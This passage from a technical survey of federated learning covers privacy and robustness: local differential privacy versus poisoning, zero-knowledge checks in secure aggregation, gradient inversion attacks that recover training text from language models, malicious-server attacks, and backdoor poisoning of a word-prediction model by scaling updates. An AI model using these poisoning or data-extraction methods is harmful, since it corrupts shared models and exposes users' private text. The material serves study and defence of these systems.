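*Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* (Cheu, Smith and Ullman, 2019) shows that local differential privacy can instead weaken robustness to poisoning. Suppose 10,000 users each hold either −1 or +1. Each reports the true value with probability 55% and the opposite value otherwise, which gives an ε of about 0.2. The average report is a tenth of the average true value, so the server multiplies it by 10.

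This also multiplies the influence of attackers. If 100 users whose value is −1 claim that it is +1 but otherwise follow the protocol, they raise the expected estimate by 0.02. If they instead change their final reports from −1 to +1, they raise it by 0.2.

Cheu and colleagues proved that every local protocol in which users send messages without further interaction has this weakness. For averages of gradients, attackers who write their own messages have about 1/ε times as much influence as attackers who only lie about their data. For word frequencies in a dictionary of d words, the factor is about √d/ε. If d = 10,000 and ε = 1, and we ignore constants and logarithms, about 1% of users could make the result useless. Federated training takes many rounds, so the theorem applies most directly to the estimate in a single round.

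These results are compatible with those of Xie and colleagues because the attackers control different things. Differential privacy limits how much the distribution of outputs can change when different data goes through the same noisy procedure. When a trusted server clips the updates and adds the noise, attackers can change only what goes into that procedure. Under local differential privacy, they can replace part of the procedure. Xie and colleagues also have a version in which users add the noise, but it assumes that attackers follow the protocol and falsify only their data. According to Allouah and colleagues, other theorists have found that privacy and robustness reinforce each other when the server is trusted.

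The two papers also differ in that Xie and colleagues measure how much attackers can change the result, while Cheu and colleagues measure how far the estimate is from the truth about honest users. A server that ignored every update and always published the same model would do perfectly on the first measure and badly on the second.

Distributed noise with secure aggregation lies between these cases. Each client adds only a small share of the noise, so the server does not have to magnify a weak signal. But clients also clip their own updates, and the server cannot check that they have. Unless something else enforces the clipping limit, a malicious client can send an update of any size, and Xie and colleagues' guarantee does not apply.

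### What worst-case bounds cannot show

A lower bound proves that every algorithm does badly on some data, but not necessarily on data from real phones or hospitals. The datasets in the trilemma proof, which contain only −1s or +1s, are much more extreme than real ones. Upper bounds cover every attack, including attacks by someone who knows all the honest updates, so real attackers may do far less damage than the bounds allow. If a certificate covers four malicious users, an attack by five may still succeed.

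The trilemma and (f, κ)-robustness limit average errors, so they also do not rule out backdoors. If a backdoor affects one input in 1,000, a model can get all of those inputs wrong while its overall accuracy falls by only 0.1 percentage points. Xie and colleagues' certificates apply to individual predictions and can cover inputs that contain a backdoor trigger, but only up to the number of malicious users the certificate allows.

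## Checking updates that the server cannot see

Secure aggregation leaves clipping to the clients, so a malicious client can skip it. Researchers have tried three ways of enforcing limits on hidden updates. Clients can prove that their updates obey a rule, several servers can check the updates jointly, or the parties can run a robust aggregation rule on hidden data. Some deployed systems use trusted hardware instead.

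### Proofs and commitments

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a client has published 10, which is 5³ modulo 23, and wants to prove that it knows the exponent without disclosing it. It picks a random exponent, 7, and sends 5⁷, which is 17 modulo 23. The server replies with a random challenge, say 4, and the client answers 7 + 4 × 3 = 19. The server checks that 5¹⁹ equals 17 × 10⁴ modulo 23, and both are 7. The random exponent 7 hides the secret 3 in the client's answer. A client that did not know the secret could prepare for one challenge but not for the others. In practice, the client derives the challenge by hashing its own messages, so the proof fits in one message.

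To prove something about its update, a client must first publish a commitment, a number that hides a value but prevents the client from changing it later. In a small example, a client commits to a value w by choosing a random number r and publishing 5ʷ × 10ʳ modulo 23. Multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of the hidden values. If one client commits to 2 with r = 3 and another to 4 with r = 1, they publish 22 and 17. Their product is 6 modulo 23, which is also the commitment to 2 + 4 = 6 with r = 3 + 1 = 4. A real system must use bases for which nobody knows how to write one as a power of the other, unlike this example, where 10 = 5³ modulo 23.

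### RoFL: a proof for every parameter

*RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) added such proofs to SecAgg+. Each client commits to every value in its update, using its masks as the random numbers in the commitments, and proves that each value lies within a fixed range. It also publishes 5 to the power of each mask. Once the server has recovered the sum of the masks, it checks this sum against the product of the published powers. A mismatch means that some client used different masks from the ones it had shared. The server cannot tell which client did so, so it abandons the round and tries again with other clients. If the two match, the server removes the masks and is left with 5 to the power of the sum of the updates. Finding that exponent is practical because the sum is fairly small.

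A limit on an update's length also requires a proof about the sum of its squared values. This sum can wrap around, which would make a large value look small. For example, the square of 45 is 2,025, which leaves a remainder of 5 modulo 101. The client must therefore prove that every value is small before it proves anything about the squares.

These proofs are slow to produce and large to upload. With 262,000 parameters, a client needed 154 seconds on a fast machine to prove that every value was in range, and 477 seconds on a weaker one. It uploaded 51 megabytes, 48 times as much as an unprotected update. To save time, the server can check only a random sample of values, which it picks after the client has committed to its update. If 0.5% of the values exceed the limit, the chance that a sample of about 3,700 misses all of them is one in 100 million. Sampling cut the client's time on the fast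 machine from 154 to 9 seconds.

An attacker who changes only a few values could still escape detection. Lycklama and colleagues think such an attack would have to be extremely sophisticated. Bell, Gascón and colleagues (2023) disagree in *ACORN*, where they object to another protocol's use of sampling because one or a few very large values can corrupt a model. Sampling also fails for limits on total length, since a single unchecked value can make the sum of squares wrap around.

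### ACORN: one proof for the whole update

ACORN commits a client to its whole update with a single 256-bit number, so the proof hardly adds to the upload. To show that a value x lies between 0 and a maximum M, the client computes 4x(M − x) + 1 and writes it as a sum of three squares. If M is 5 and x is 3, the result is 25 = 0² + 3² + 4². If x is 7, the result is −55, which can't be a sum of squares because it is negative. Every non-negative whole number of this form is a sum of three squares, so an honest client always finds one.

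Wrapping is a danger here too, because −55 looks positive modulo a large number. The client therefore also proves that random combinations of its values and the squared numbers are small. The resulting bound may be millions of times too loose, but it still rules out wrapping because ACORN's modulus is above 2²⁵⁰.

In ACORN, each client sends 1,032 kilobytes, compared with 1,030 in SecAgg+, when there are 1,000 clients, each update has 262,144 values, and up to 5% of clients are malicious and 5% drop out. If up to a third are malicious and a third drop out, each ACORN client sends only 1,064 kilobytes.

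The table shows the resources needed to enforce a length limit on updates to an image-recognition model with 273,000 parameters, as a multiple of those needed to train with ordinary secure aggregation. Lycklama and colleagues used 48 clients.

| | Computation | Data sent |
|---|---|---|
| RoFL | 106× | 36× |
| RoFL with compressed updates | 10× | 5× |
| ACORN | 4.8× | 1.01× |

The compressed version trains only 40,000 numbers, which a fixed random matrix expands into changes to the full model. This slightly reduces accuracy.

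All the multiples include training time, so they understate how much longer aggregation takes with proofs. In ACORN's test, a client trained for 20.75 seconds per round. Ordinary secure aggregation added about 0.16 seconds, while aggregation with proofs added almost 80 seconds, about 500 times as much. Those times are for a laptop, and the cryptographic work took about three times as long on a Pixel 6 Pro phone.

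Clients can also prove more about an update than its length. In *Efficient Byzantine-Robust and Provably Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024), the server trains a reference model on its own clean dataset, and each client proves that its model is close to the reference in distance and direction. This rules out more attacks than checking length alone, but honest clients with unusual data may fail the test if the server's dataset doesn't represent the clients well.

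### Removing cheaters without losing the round

A client can send a valid proof and still disrupt the sum by giving other clients inconsistent masks or shares. In ACORN-detect, the basic version of ACORN, the clients jointly prove that their masks add up to the total the server recovered. If this proof or any individual client's proof fails, the server abandons the round, so one malicious client could block every round it joins.

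ACORN-robust removes the cheaters instead. Both clients in each pair of neighbours commit to the mask they share, and the server compares the commitments. If they differ, at least one of the two clients is cheating. Two malicious neighbours could agree to commit to the same false mask, so clients have to commit to shares of their secrets before they learn who their neighbours are. Finding and excluding all the cheaters takes several more rounds of messages.

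EIFFeL (Roy Chowdhury and co-workers, 2022) makes the clients check one another. Each client splits its whole update into shares for all the others, along with a proof that they can verify jointly. Clients report faulty shares, and the server excludes any client that draws too many complaints. If there are only a few, the server makes the accused client publish the disputed shares, which are too few to reveal the update. But the traffic grows with the square of the number of clients. Bell and colleagues cite 94 megabytes per client for 100 clients and updates of only 10,000 values, and extrapolate to 240 gigabytes for 1,000 clients and 262,144 values.

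*Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) uses a committee of 512 clients. As in Willow, each contributing client encrypts its update, and the server needs only the sum of the keys to decrypt the sum of the updates. The client splits its key into shares for the committee and commits to each share. It also proves that the shares belong together, that it encrypted its update correctly and that the update is within the limits. The server drops every client whose proofs fail.

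A malicious client can pass these tests and then send a committee member a different share from the one it committed to. In the earlier secret-sharing example, clients 1 and 2 had secrets of 42 and 10. Their shares were 59 and 15 at position 1, and 76 and 20 at position 2. Suppose client 3 sends a valid share of 7 to the first committee member and a faulty share to the second, and the second member ignores the faulty share. The members then report totals of 81 and 96, and the server calculates 2 × 81 − 96 = 66 instead of 52, the sum of the first two clients' secrets.

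The second member therefore has to complain by revealing the faulty share and proving that it decrypted the share correctly. The proof prevents a malicious member from framing an honest client. The server then tells the committee to leave client 3 out. Malicious members may still report false totals, but the server can correct these because the committee's answers contain redundant information.

A malicious client could exploit complaints by copying an honest client's encrypted share, submitting it as its own and waiting for a complaint to reveal the contents. Armadillo prevents this by tying each encrypted share to its sender's identity, which makes a copy invalid. An invalid message is enough to prove the complaint, so nobody has to decrypt it in public.

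Armadillo needs three rounds of messages, compared with 9 to 13 for ACORN-robust in cohorts of 500 to 2,000 clients. Extra rounds add more delay than sending the messages does, because some clients answer late every time. If a protocol tolerates 10% dropouts in total, each of 10 rounds may lose only 1%, so the server has to wait longer in every round. In simulations with 1,000 clients, 10% dropouts and updates of about 1,000 to 16,000 values, Armadillo took 37 to 55 seconds and ACORN-robust at least 203 to 341. The figures for ACORN-robust are estimates, because its designers had not implemented it.

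Both protocols assume an honest-but-curious server. RoFL and ACORN-detect are also claimed to protect updates from a malicious server, but Ma and colleagues dispute the evidence for this. The 2017 proof of secure aggregation against a malicious server relies on choosing some hash function outputs after the clients have sent their masked updates. Those outputs can no longer be chosen once a client has committed to its masks and proved that it used them correctly. Ma and colleagues add that this does not make such a protocol impossible. Bell and colleagues say that the full version of their paper contains a formal proof.

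### Sharing the check between servers

Using two servers that do not collude makes the task much easier. Each client splits each value into two random shares and sends one to each server. Each server adds up the shares it receives, and adding the two totals gives the sum of the clients' values. Clients share no masks, so the servers have no masks to remove when a client drops out.

Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh showed in *Prio* (2017) how servers can also check such shares. Suppose a value x should be 0 or 1, which is the same as saying that x² = x. Servers can add shares without help, but they cannot multiply them. The client therefore also sends shares of a random number a and of its square. The servers reveal x − a to each other, which says nothing about x because a is random. If this difference is d, then

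$$x^2 = d^2 + 2da + a^2$$

and each server can calculate its share of the right-hand side alone. With x = 1 and a = 30, d is −29, and the formula gives 841 − 1,740 + 900 = 1. The servers then compare their shares of x² − x and accept the value if these add up to 0. Because a client could lie about a², Prio adds a random test that checks all the multiplications at once and needs very little traffic between servers.

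ELSA, a 2023 system by Rathee and co-workers, applies this approach to federated learning. Its clients supply the random numbers that the servers use for multiplication, so the servers don't have to generate them together. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that some systems with several servers run faster than those with one, but they object that it is hard to ensure the servers do not collude when one organisation owns them all.

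The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, is standardising this arrangement as the Distributed Aggregation Protocol (DAP). DAP is meant for collecting statistics rather than training models. *The Distributed Aggregation Protocol* (Geoghegan, 2024) describes its use in Divvi Up, a service that splits people's measurements between two servers. A common standard would let different organisations run the two servers with different software.

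DAP is still a working document, and its latest version is draft 21, by Wood and four co-authors. According to the document history of Pitman, Patton and colleagues (2026), *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement*, the IETF working group made a last call for comments in September 2025 and asked for a revision that December. The group was also waiting for a separate specification of the checks to be completed.

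### Running a robust rule on hidden updates

Checking each update against a limit does not show whether it differs from the rest, which Krum and similar rules are designed to detect. These rules can run on secret shares, but they are slow. Most designs use distance-based rules because comparing two hidden numbers is slower than multiplying them, and the median and trimmed mean need many comparisons.

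In BREA, a 2020 protocol by So, Güler and Avestimehr, clients exchange shares of their updates and use them to calculate shares of the squared distance between each pair of updates. The server reconstructs the distances, selects clients with a variant of Krum, and asks for the sum of the selected updates. In the same year, He, Karimireddy and Jaggi proposed a version with two servers. One server learns the distances and makes the selection, while the other learns only the resulting aggregate.

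The distances between updates can reveal a lot about the updates themselves. In the three-client example at the start, A, B and C had updates of +0.5, −0.1 and +0.2. A and B are 0.6 apart and C is 0.3 from each, so C must be midway between them. A server that also learns the plain sum, 0.6, can conclude that C's update is 0.2 and that A and B have 0.5 and −0.1 in some order. With a million parameters, countless arrangements fit the same distances, so the server learns much less, but it can still see which clients have similar data. It can also test a guess about a client's data by training on the guessed data, submitting the result through a client it controls and checking whether the two updates are unusually close.

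Keeping the distances hidden as well takes much more work. *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a private version of a robust rule called FLAME took 14,840 seconds, or about four hours, to run one round with 32 clients. The model was ResNet-18, an image-recognition network with about 11 million parameters. With 496 pairs of clients and that many parameters, calculating all the distances takes about 5.5 billion hidden multiplications.

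Zhang and colleagues shrink the updates before calculating distances. Two servers hold secret shares of every update and multiply their shares by the same public random matrix, which approximately preserves distances. Each server can do this alone because the matrix is public. If each shrunken update had 1,000 numbers, the 496 pairwise distances among 32 clients would take about 500,000 multiplications on hidden values. The servers then filter the clients and add up the accepted full-size updates. The distances stay hidden, and the filter returns only a list of accepted clients.

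The approximation may let some malicious updates through, so the servers also clip the updates they accept. Zhang and colleagues report almost the same resistance to attacks as with exact distances. They assume that fewer than half of the clients are malicious and that both servers follow the protocol and do not collude.

*Privacy-Preserving and Verifiable Approximate Distributed Coded Computing* avoids heavy cryptography by accepting some leakage. Each participant draws a curve through its data and several random noise values, then gives every other participant one point on the curve. The participants compute on these points, and a coordinator estimates the result from the answers that arrive, so a few missing answers only make the estimate less accurate. The framework combines this technique with existing robust rules. Unlike shares in Shamir's scheme, the points reveal something about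 the data to participants who collude, because the noise is drawn from a normal distribution. The paper gives an upper bound on this leakage, and the bound falls as the noise grows.

### Updates that are valid but harmful

Length limits stop a client from dominating the sum with one enormous update, but a short, well-formed update can still be harmful. Suppose the limit is 1 and a cohort has 1,000 clients, 10 of them malicious. Together, the attackers can move the sum by 10 in any direction they like. If the honest clients all have data relevant to the attackers' target, their updates will far outweigh the attack. But if the attackers target an input that honest clients almost never see, such as a rare way of writing a 7, few honest updates will counteract it.

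Lycklama and colleagues argue that this weakness comes from learning itself, because a useful model has to learn from rare examples, and an attacker's false examples look just like rare ones. The attacker only has to mislabel its data and can otherwise follow the protocol. A limit strict enough to block this would also stop the model from learning from honest clients with unusual data. Rules that compare updates have a similar problem.

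### Checking the training itself

In *OPFL*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) try to verify how a client produced its update. The client commits to its training data before training begins, and to each gradient before it knows which rounds will be audited. In an audited round, a committee repeats the training step on secret shares of the data and compares the resulting gradient with the client's. The committee reveals only whether the client passed.

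Even honest results never match exactly, because graphics processors and secret-sharing programs round numbers differently. Su and colleagues therefore measure the usual differences in advance and allow for somewhat larger ones. Measuring too few training steps makes the test too strict. When a language model received longer inputs than before, a test based on measurements from 20 steps rejected 32% of honest steps, but one based on 100 steps rejected none.

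No attack succeeded when the committee audited every step, even when the attacker knew the test and optimised against it. Attacks tailored to RoFL's length limit changed up to 90.5% of a small image model's tested predictions. But the comparison puts RoFL at a disadvantage, because the experiment applied the malicious gradient directly instead of averaging it with honest ones.

Repeating every step is too slow, so OPFL audits only a sample. For five clients, 1,000 rounds and a model with 61,700 parameters, Su and colleagues estimate 1,920 seconds for a full replay and 19.5 seconds for auditing 1% of the steps. They estimate 12,190 seconds for zero-knowledge proofs of the same training, extrapolating from another team's measurements. All three estimates exclude communication time.

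At an audit rate of 1%, a client that cheats in 100 rounds has a 63% chance of being caught, but one that cheats once has only a 1% chance. One round may be enough to plant a backdoor, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues did. OPFL tries to deter cheating by requiring a deposit that clients lose if they fail an audit. Su and colleagues calculate the deposit from the computing time that a lazy client would save, and acknowledge that an attacker may have much more to gain.

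OPFL also does not check whether the data is genuine. A client that commits to photographs with false labels and then trains on them exactly as instructed will pass every audit.

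## Experiments that recover training data from updates and sums

Secure aggregation reveals only the sum of a cohort's updates, but its proof does not limit what that sum reveals about the data. Researchers have tested how much leaks from their own models using gradient inversion attacks, which reconstruct training examples from an update or an aggregate.

### Images from one client's update

*Deep Leakage from Gradients* introduced the basic attack in 2019. The attacker has a client's gradient and the model that produced it. They start with a random-noise image and a random label, compute the gradient these would give, and adjust the pixels and label in small steps to bring that gradient closer to the real one. Once the two match, the image usually resembles the client's. In 2020, Geiping and co-workers made the method work on larger networks by comparing only the gradients' directions,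 not their lengths, and by favouring smooth images.

Attacks of this kind work best when the update comes from only a few images, because many different batches can produce nearly the same average gradient. *Robbing the Fed* (Fowl, Geiping and colleagues, 2021) reports that one of the best attacks of the time recovered only 28% of the images in a batch of 48, even by a generous measure.

For some layers, the attacker can recover the inputs by dividing one part of the gradient by another. A neuron multiplies each input by a weight and adds a constant, the bias. Suppose its inputs are 3 and 7, and training computes an error signal of 0.2 for its output. The gradient for each weight is the input times the error signal, so 0.6 and 1.4, and the gradient for the bias is the error signal itself. Dividing 0.6 and 1.4 by 0.2 gives back 3 and 7. If the batch also contains an example with inputs of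 5 and 1 and an error signal of 0.3, the summed gradients are 2.1 and 1.7 for the weights and 0.5 for the bias. Division now gives 4.2 and 3.4, a blend of the two examples.

### Text and the hidden-dimension limit

Text is harder to recover by making small adjustments to a guess, because words are discrete. But a model's vocabulary is finite, and *DAGER* (2024) describes an attack that tests every entry in it.

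A language model turns each token (a word or word fragment) into a vector with as many values as the model's hidden dimension, which is 768 for the small version of GPT-2. In the first attention layer, the columns of the gradient are combinations of the vectors of the tokens in the client's text. If vectors had only three values and the text had two tokens, every column would lie in the plane that the two tokens' vectors span. Other tokens' vectors would almost certainly lie outside this plane, so the attacker could rule them out. To find the order of the tokens, the attacker repeats the test on the second layer, where each vector also depends on the preceding tokens, and extends the sentences one token at a time.

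The test fails when there are too many tokens. Three tokens generally fill the three-dimensional space, so every entry in the vocabulary passes. With 32 sentences from film reviews, DAGER recovered 98% of the words from GPT-2. Larger models can leak more text. With 128 sentences, DAGER recovered none of the words from GPT-2, but 99.7% from a version of LLaMa-2 with a hidden dimension of 4,096.

DAGER's test also needs precise gradients. Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, replaced the test with a gradual search. Their attack starts from random vectors, moves them towards the spaces defined by the gradients of 15 layers, and picks the nearest tokens. They tried both attacks on a Gemma model with four billion parameters, using passages of 16 tokens. Without noise, DAGER recovered 94% of the tokens in a single passage and TIGER recovered 99%. Adding noise with a standard deviation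 of 0.00001 to each value of the gradient reduced DAGER's recovery to zero and TIGER's to 97%. With noise of 0.001, TIGER recovered 71% of the tokens in a single passage, but only 19% in a batch of eight.

Kalikman and colleagues describe these as attacks on defences in the style of differential privacy, but they did not clip the gradients or calculate an ε. The strongest noise they tested the attacks against was only about a tenth of what the model could take before its accuracy dropped. TIGER has the same token limit as DAGER, and the attacker must know the number of passages and the length of each.

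*SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) attacks larger batches. The attack generates many candidate sentences and computes the gradient each would produce. It picks the candidate that best explains the observed gradient, subtracts that candidate's contribution, and repeats. With 16 long film reviews and the model GPT-J-6B, it scored 76 out of 100 on a measure of matching word sequences, compared with 32 for DAGER. The attacker in these experiments was a server that saw the average gradient of one client's batch.

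### When another client is the attacker

Shrikanth and colleagues assumed a much weaker attacker, an ordinary client that follows the protocol and computes the average gradient of all the other clients from two successive versions of the shared model. Secure aggregation does not hinder this attack, because the attacker never needs an individual update.

The attack first uses the changed rows of the embedding table to work out which tokens occur in the other clients' text. It then builds candidate sentences from these tokens, using the output layer's gradient for each token, which contains traces of the text before it, and the model's own estimate of which words are likely to follow one another. In one test, the attack recovered 100 sentences using both, 48 without the estimate and none without the traces.

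Most candidate sentences are wrong, so the attack checks each one by computing the gradient it would have produced. If the sentence was in the data, the aggregate should contain this gradient in the same proportion for each of the sentence's words. Words that also occur in other sentences distort the comparison, so the attack accepts a sentence if the proportions for at least three of its words agree and one of those words is near the end.

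The following example shows why subtracting a recovered sentence exposes other sentences. It uses one number for each word's gradient, while a real model uses hundreds. The last word of each sentence is missing because the model never uses it to predict another word.

| | ask | Lee | to | call | back | has |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ask Lee to call back soon" | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| "Lee has to leave" | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
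| Sum | 3 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 6 |

The attacker sees only the sum. For the first sentence, dividing the sum by the sentence's gradient gives 1 for "ask", "call" and "back", so the attacker accepts it. For the second sentence, the ratios are 1.4 for "Lee", 1 for "has" and 5 for "to", so the attacker rejects it. Subtracting the first sentence's gradient from the sum leaves 5, 6 and 1 for these three words. The second sentence's ratios are now all 1, so the attacker accepts it too. The attacker repeats the procedure until a pass finds no new sentences.

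Shrikanth and colleagues tested the attack on Pythia-160M, Pythia-410M and GPT-J-6B, which have hidden dimensions of 768, 1,024 and 4,096. The text came from film reviews, emails from the energy company Enron, and medical papers. The main experiments had between 4 and 32 clients and between 256 and 65,536 tokens in the aggregate. When the aggregate contained four times as many tokens as the hidden dimension, the attack recovered up to 80.2% of the sentences exactly. Text recovered from the emails included names, addresses and phone numbers.

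In one setting, four clients each trained Pythia-160M on 32 film-review sentences of 16 tokens (2,048 tokens in total). The attack recovered 100 of the 128 sentences word for word and produced no false ones. It found 51 in the first pass, and subtraction allowed it to find the other 49.

Recovery falls quickly as the aggregate grows. For the same model and 16-token sentences, the attack recovered these numbers of sentences:

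| Sentences in the aggregate | Tokens per hidden dimension | Film reviews | Emails | Medical papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 2.7 | 100 | 123 | 117 |
| 512 | 10.7 | 42 | 48 | 76 |

Recovery approached zero in still larger aggregates. The total number of sentences seems to matter more than the number of clients contributing them. With 512 eight-token sentences, the attack recovered 43% when 64 clients had eight sentences each, and 41% when four clients had 128 each. Summing over a few clients with a lot of text may therefore hide each sentence about as well as summing over many clients with little text.

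In longer texts, some of the sentences the attack accepts are wrong, although Shrikanth and colleagues emphasise that all of them are genuine. Among emails of up to 64 tokens, 80% of the accepted sentences were correct, and at 96 tokens only 67% were. Three earlier attacks, including DAGER and SOMP, recovered no sentences exactly in any setting. However, DAGER could not have scored an exact match, because it cannot recover the last token of a sentence in this kind of training. On measures that give credit for partial matches, the new attack still did better in almost all settings.

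The full attack works only on parallel-residual models such as Pythia and GPT-J. Each block in these models runs its attention and feed-forward parts in parallel, so the input to the first feed-forward part depends on a single token, and the attacker can recompute it. Most language models run the two parts one after the other. GPT-2 does this and also uses the same table for reading and predicting words, so Shrikanth and colleagues had to leave out part of the attack. Across all tests on GPT-2, the attack accepted 57 sentences, of which 38 were correct, and it found none when the aggregate contained 512 sentences. On Mistral-7B, it recovered 7 of 32 short sentences.

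Clipping did not help, and the attack still recovered 100 of 128 sentences. This is expected, since clipping shrinks a gradient without changing its direction. Adding noise to the shared gradient reduced recovery to zero at every noise level tested. This test does not establish a differential privacy guarantee, because the researchers did not match the noise to a clipping limit or calculate the privacy loss. The attack accepts a sentence only if the numbers agree very closely, and noise disrupts this check as it did DAGER's. TIGER recovered text despite noise that had stopped DAGER, so a later attack may also overcome the noise used here.

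Recovery also depends on how the server updates the model. When the server used FedAdam, an adaptive method, the attack recovered no training data in the first round, because FedAdam rescales each parameter's change until little more than its sign remains. Shrikanth and colleagues warn that an attack designed for FedAdam might still succeed.

### Servers that alter the model

A malicious server can do much more, because it chooses the model on which the clients compute their updates. Fowl and colleagues added a layer in which each neuron responds only to images brighter than its own threshold. If exactly one image falls between two neighbouring thresholds, subtracting one neuron's gradient from the other's isolates that image.

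In the earlier example with two inputs, suppose both training examples are bright enough to activate the first neuron, giving gradients of 2.1, 1.7 and 0.5. Only the second example activates the next neuron, giving 1.5, 0.3 and 0.3. Subtracting these from the first neuron's gradients leaves 0.6, 1.4 and 0.2. Dividing the first two differences by the third recovers the first example exactly, as 3 and 7.

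Fowl and colleagues used 128 such thresholds to recover most of a batch of 64 photographs almost perfectly. They also tested a version designed to recover just one image, which adds only about 1% to the model's size. It recovered an exact copy of a picture of a minibus, including the licence plate, from a gradient averaged over 16,384 photographs. They calculated that a server can choose the thresholds so that it recovers one image in every four batches on average, regardless of batch size.

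*No More Guessing* adjusts the thresholds from round to round, so the server no longer has to know roughly how brightness varies among the clients' images. It also adds a mathematical test of whether exactly one record lies between two thresholds. The test matters most for tables of numbers, where an attacker can't tell by looking whether a reconstructed record is real or a blend of several. However, the attack assumes that each client computes a single gradient on all of its data.

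In Fowl and colleagues' attack, the server recovers an image from the sum of all clients' updates, so it doesn't learn whose image it is unless the image itself reveals this. Pasquini and colleagues showed that a server can also target a chosen client. It sends that client the normal model and sends everyone else a manipulated model whose gradient is zero on any data. The secure sum then equals the target's update, however many clients take part. For example, if three clients would normally send +0.5, −0.1 and +0.2, and the second and third receive the manipulated model, the sum is 0.5 + 0 + 0, which is the first client's update.

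A version that is harder to detect controls the gradient of only a few parameters, perhaps two out of millions. The server alters the target's model so that these parameters have a nonzero gradient only if the target's data has a particular property, such as containing a certain record. It alters the other clients' models so that the same parameters always have a gradient of zero.

*On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) recommends that clients check that they all received the same model. This would stop Pasquini and colleagues' attack, but not Fowl and colleagues' attack, in which every client receives the same altered model.

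### Comparing sums from different rounds

Several sums together may reveal individual updates even if each sum alone hides them. If three clients each repeated their own update every round, and the sum was 0.6 with all three but 0.4 without the third, the third client's update would have to be 0.2. Lam and co-workers used this idea in an attack that extracts individual contributions from many rounds of sums.

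Real updates change from round to round, which makes this much harder. Pasquini and colleagues point out that the attack works only if the server sends the same model every time, each client trains on the same data every time, and the server has some extra information about who took part. Hospitals that join every round with a fixed dataset might meet the second condition, but the attack cannot work on phones that take part only once.

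### Testing whether someone's data is in the sum

Membership inference attacks try to determine only whether a certain record was in the training data. *Secure Aggregation Is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks* (Ngo et al., 2024) tests whether a server that knows two updates a client might have sent can tell from the sum which one it was. The other clients' updates act as noise, but Ngo and co-workers found that this noise gives weak protection even in a single round, because updates have so many parameters.

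Suppose 1,000 clients send updates of length 1 with a million parameters, pointing in random directions. The two possible updates from the target are then about 1.41 apart. The other 999 updates add up to a vector about 32 long, but it is spread over a million dimensions, so its component along the line between the two possibilities is typically only about 0.03 long. The server can therefore tell which update the target sent almost every time.

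This example favours the attacker. In real training, clients' updates partly point the same way, so the server would also have to estimate what the other clients' updates have in common. If the two possible updates differ only because of one record among thousands, they may be less than 0.03 apart, and the other clients' updates would hide the difference. The server must also know nearly all of the client's data to compute the two possibilities. Differential privacy is designed to protect against an attacker who knows this much, and the test shows that adding up many updates does not by itself provide that protection.

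### How realistic the attacks are

The common objection that gradient inversion succeeds only under artificial conditions, such as small batches, few local training steps or known labels, is weakest on labels. TIGER does not need them, and when a model learns to predict the next word, the labels are the words of the text. *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) notes that some attacks do assume the attacker knows the correct labels or the exact length of each text, which may be unrealistic.

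Many local steps make an attack harder but do not prevent it. The server sees the model before and after a client's training, but not the steps in between. *A Path Integral Surrogate for Multi-Step Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning* (Ghosh and Bhattacharya, 2026) estimates the missing path as a curve and averages the gradient at seven points along it. This recovered recognisable images after 100 local steps and somewhat poorer ones after 250. The images were at most 32 pixels wide, the networks were small, and the server saw a single client's update. For text, *DAGER* reports 95% recovery from 16 sentences after ten passes over a client's data.

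Batch size is a more serious limitation, and it applies directly to secure aggregation because the sum of a cohort's updates is like the gradient of one much larger batch (*ARES*, 2026). Sums over a few clients can still leak training data. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) reports recovering some information about small images from securely aggregated updates, using a model that had learned what realistic images look like. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) warns that the same may happen when a limited number of institutions train a language model together.

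A cohort of phones can train on far more text than any of the text experiments used. If 1,000 phones each trained on 100 sentences of 10 tokens, the sum would cover a million tokens, about 1,300 times the hidden dimension of Pythia-160M. Shrikanth and colleagues' attack found few sentences when the number of tokens was only 11 times the hidden dimension. None of these attacks would let a server or client that follows the protocol reconstruct text from a sum over a million tokens. However, no theorem rules out such a reconstruction, and Shrikanth and colleagues' attack passed a limit that had stopped DAGER two years earlier.

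A malicious server can make most of the cohort's data contribute nothing to the part of the sum it reads. A cohort of 1,000 phones may then protect a user no better than a cohort of ten, unless the phones can check the model they receive or add enough noise themselves.

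## Poisoning experiments on systems with privacy protections

Secure aggregation hides a poisoned update without weakening it, because the server still applies the same sum to the model. In the backdoor experiments by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the server could see individual updates but used only their average, so the results also hold for a server that sees only the total.

### Backdoors hidden in the sum

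The attacker enlarges its update to make up for the averaging. The word-prediction test used posts by 83,293 Reddit users, with 100 users taking part in each round, so the attacker multiplied its update by 100. The modulus in secure aggregation would not prevent this, because it has to be large enough for the largest possible sum of 100 honest updates, and a single client can submit an update as large as that sum.

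One such round was enough to plant the backdoor, but one round of altering only the training data was not.

Honest clients' later updates gradually erase a backdoor, but even a weak one lasted more than 20 rounds. Backdoors with unusual triggers lasted longer, probably because few honest clients had data that would overwrite them. These backdoors also required smaller updates. To make the model suggest "delicious" at the end of a sentence about pasta, the attacker needed an update of length 53 if the preceding word was "is", but only 27 if it was the much rarer "tastes".

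### Length limits and weak noise

The obvious defence is to limit the length of each update. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) assumes that the attacker knows the limit and always stays within it. Under that assumption, discarding updates that exceed the limit works no better than clipping them. If an attacker in a cohort of 100 clients multiplies its update by 100, clipping can reduce its share of the average to 1%, the same as an ordinary client's.

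Sun and colleagues also tested what they called weak differential privacy, which adds a little noise after clipping. They chose the amount of noise to stop attacks, not to provide a useful privacy guarantee.

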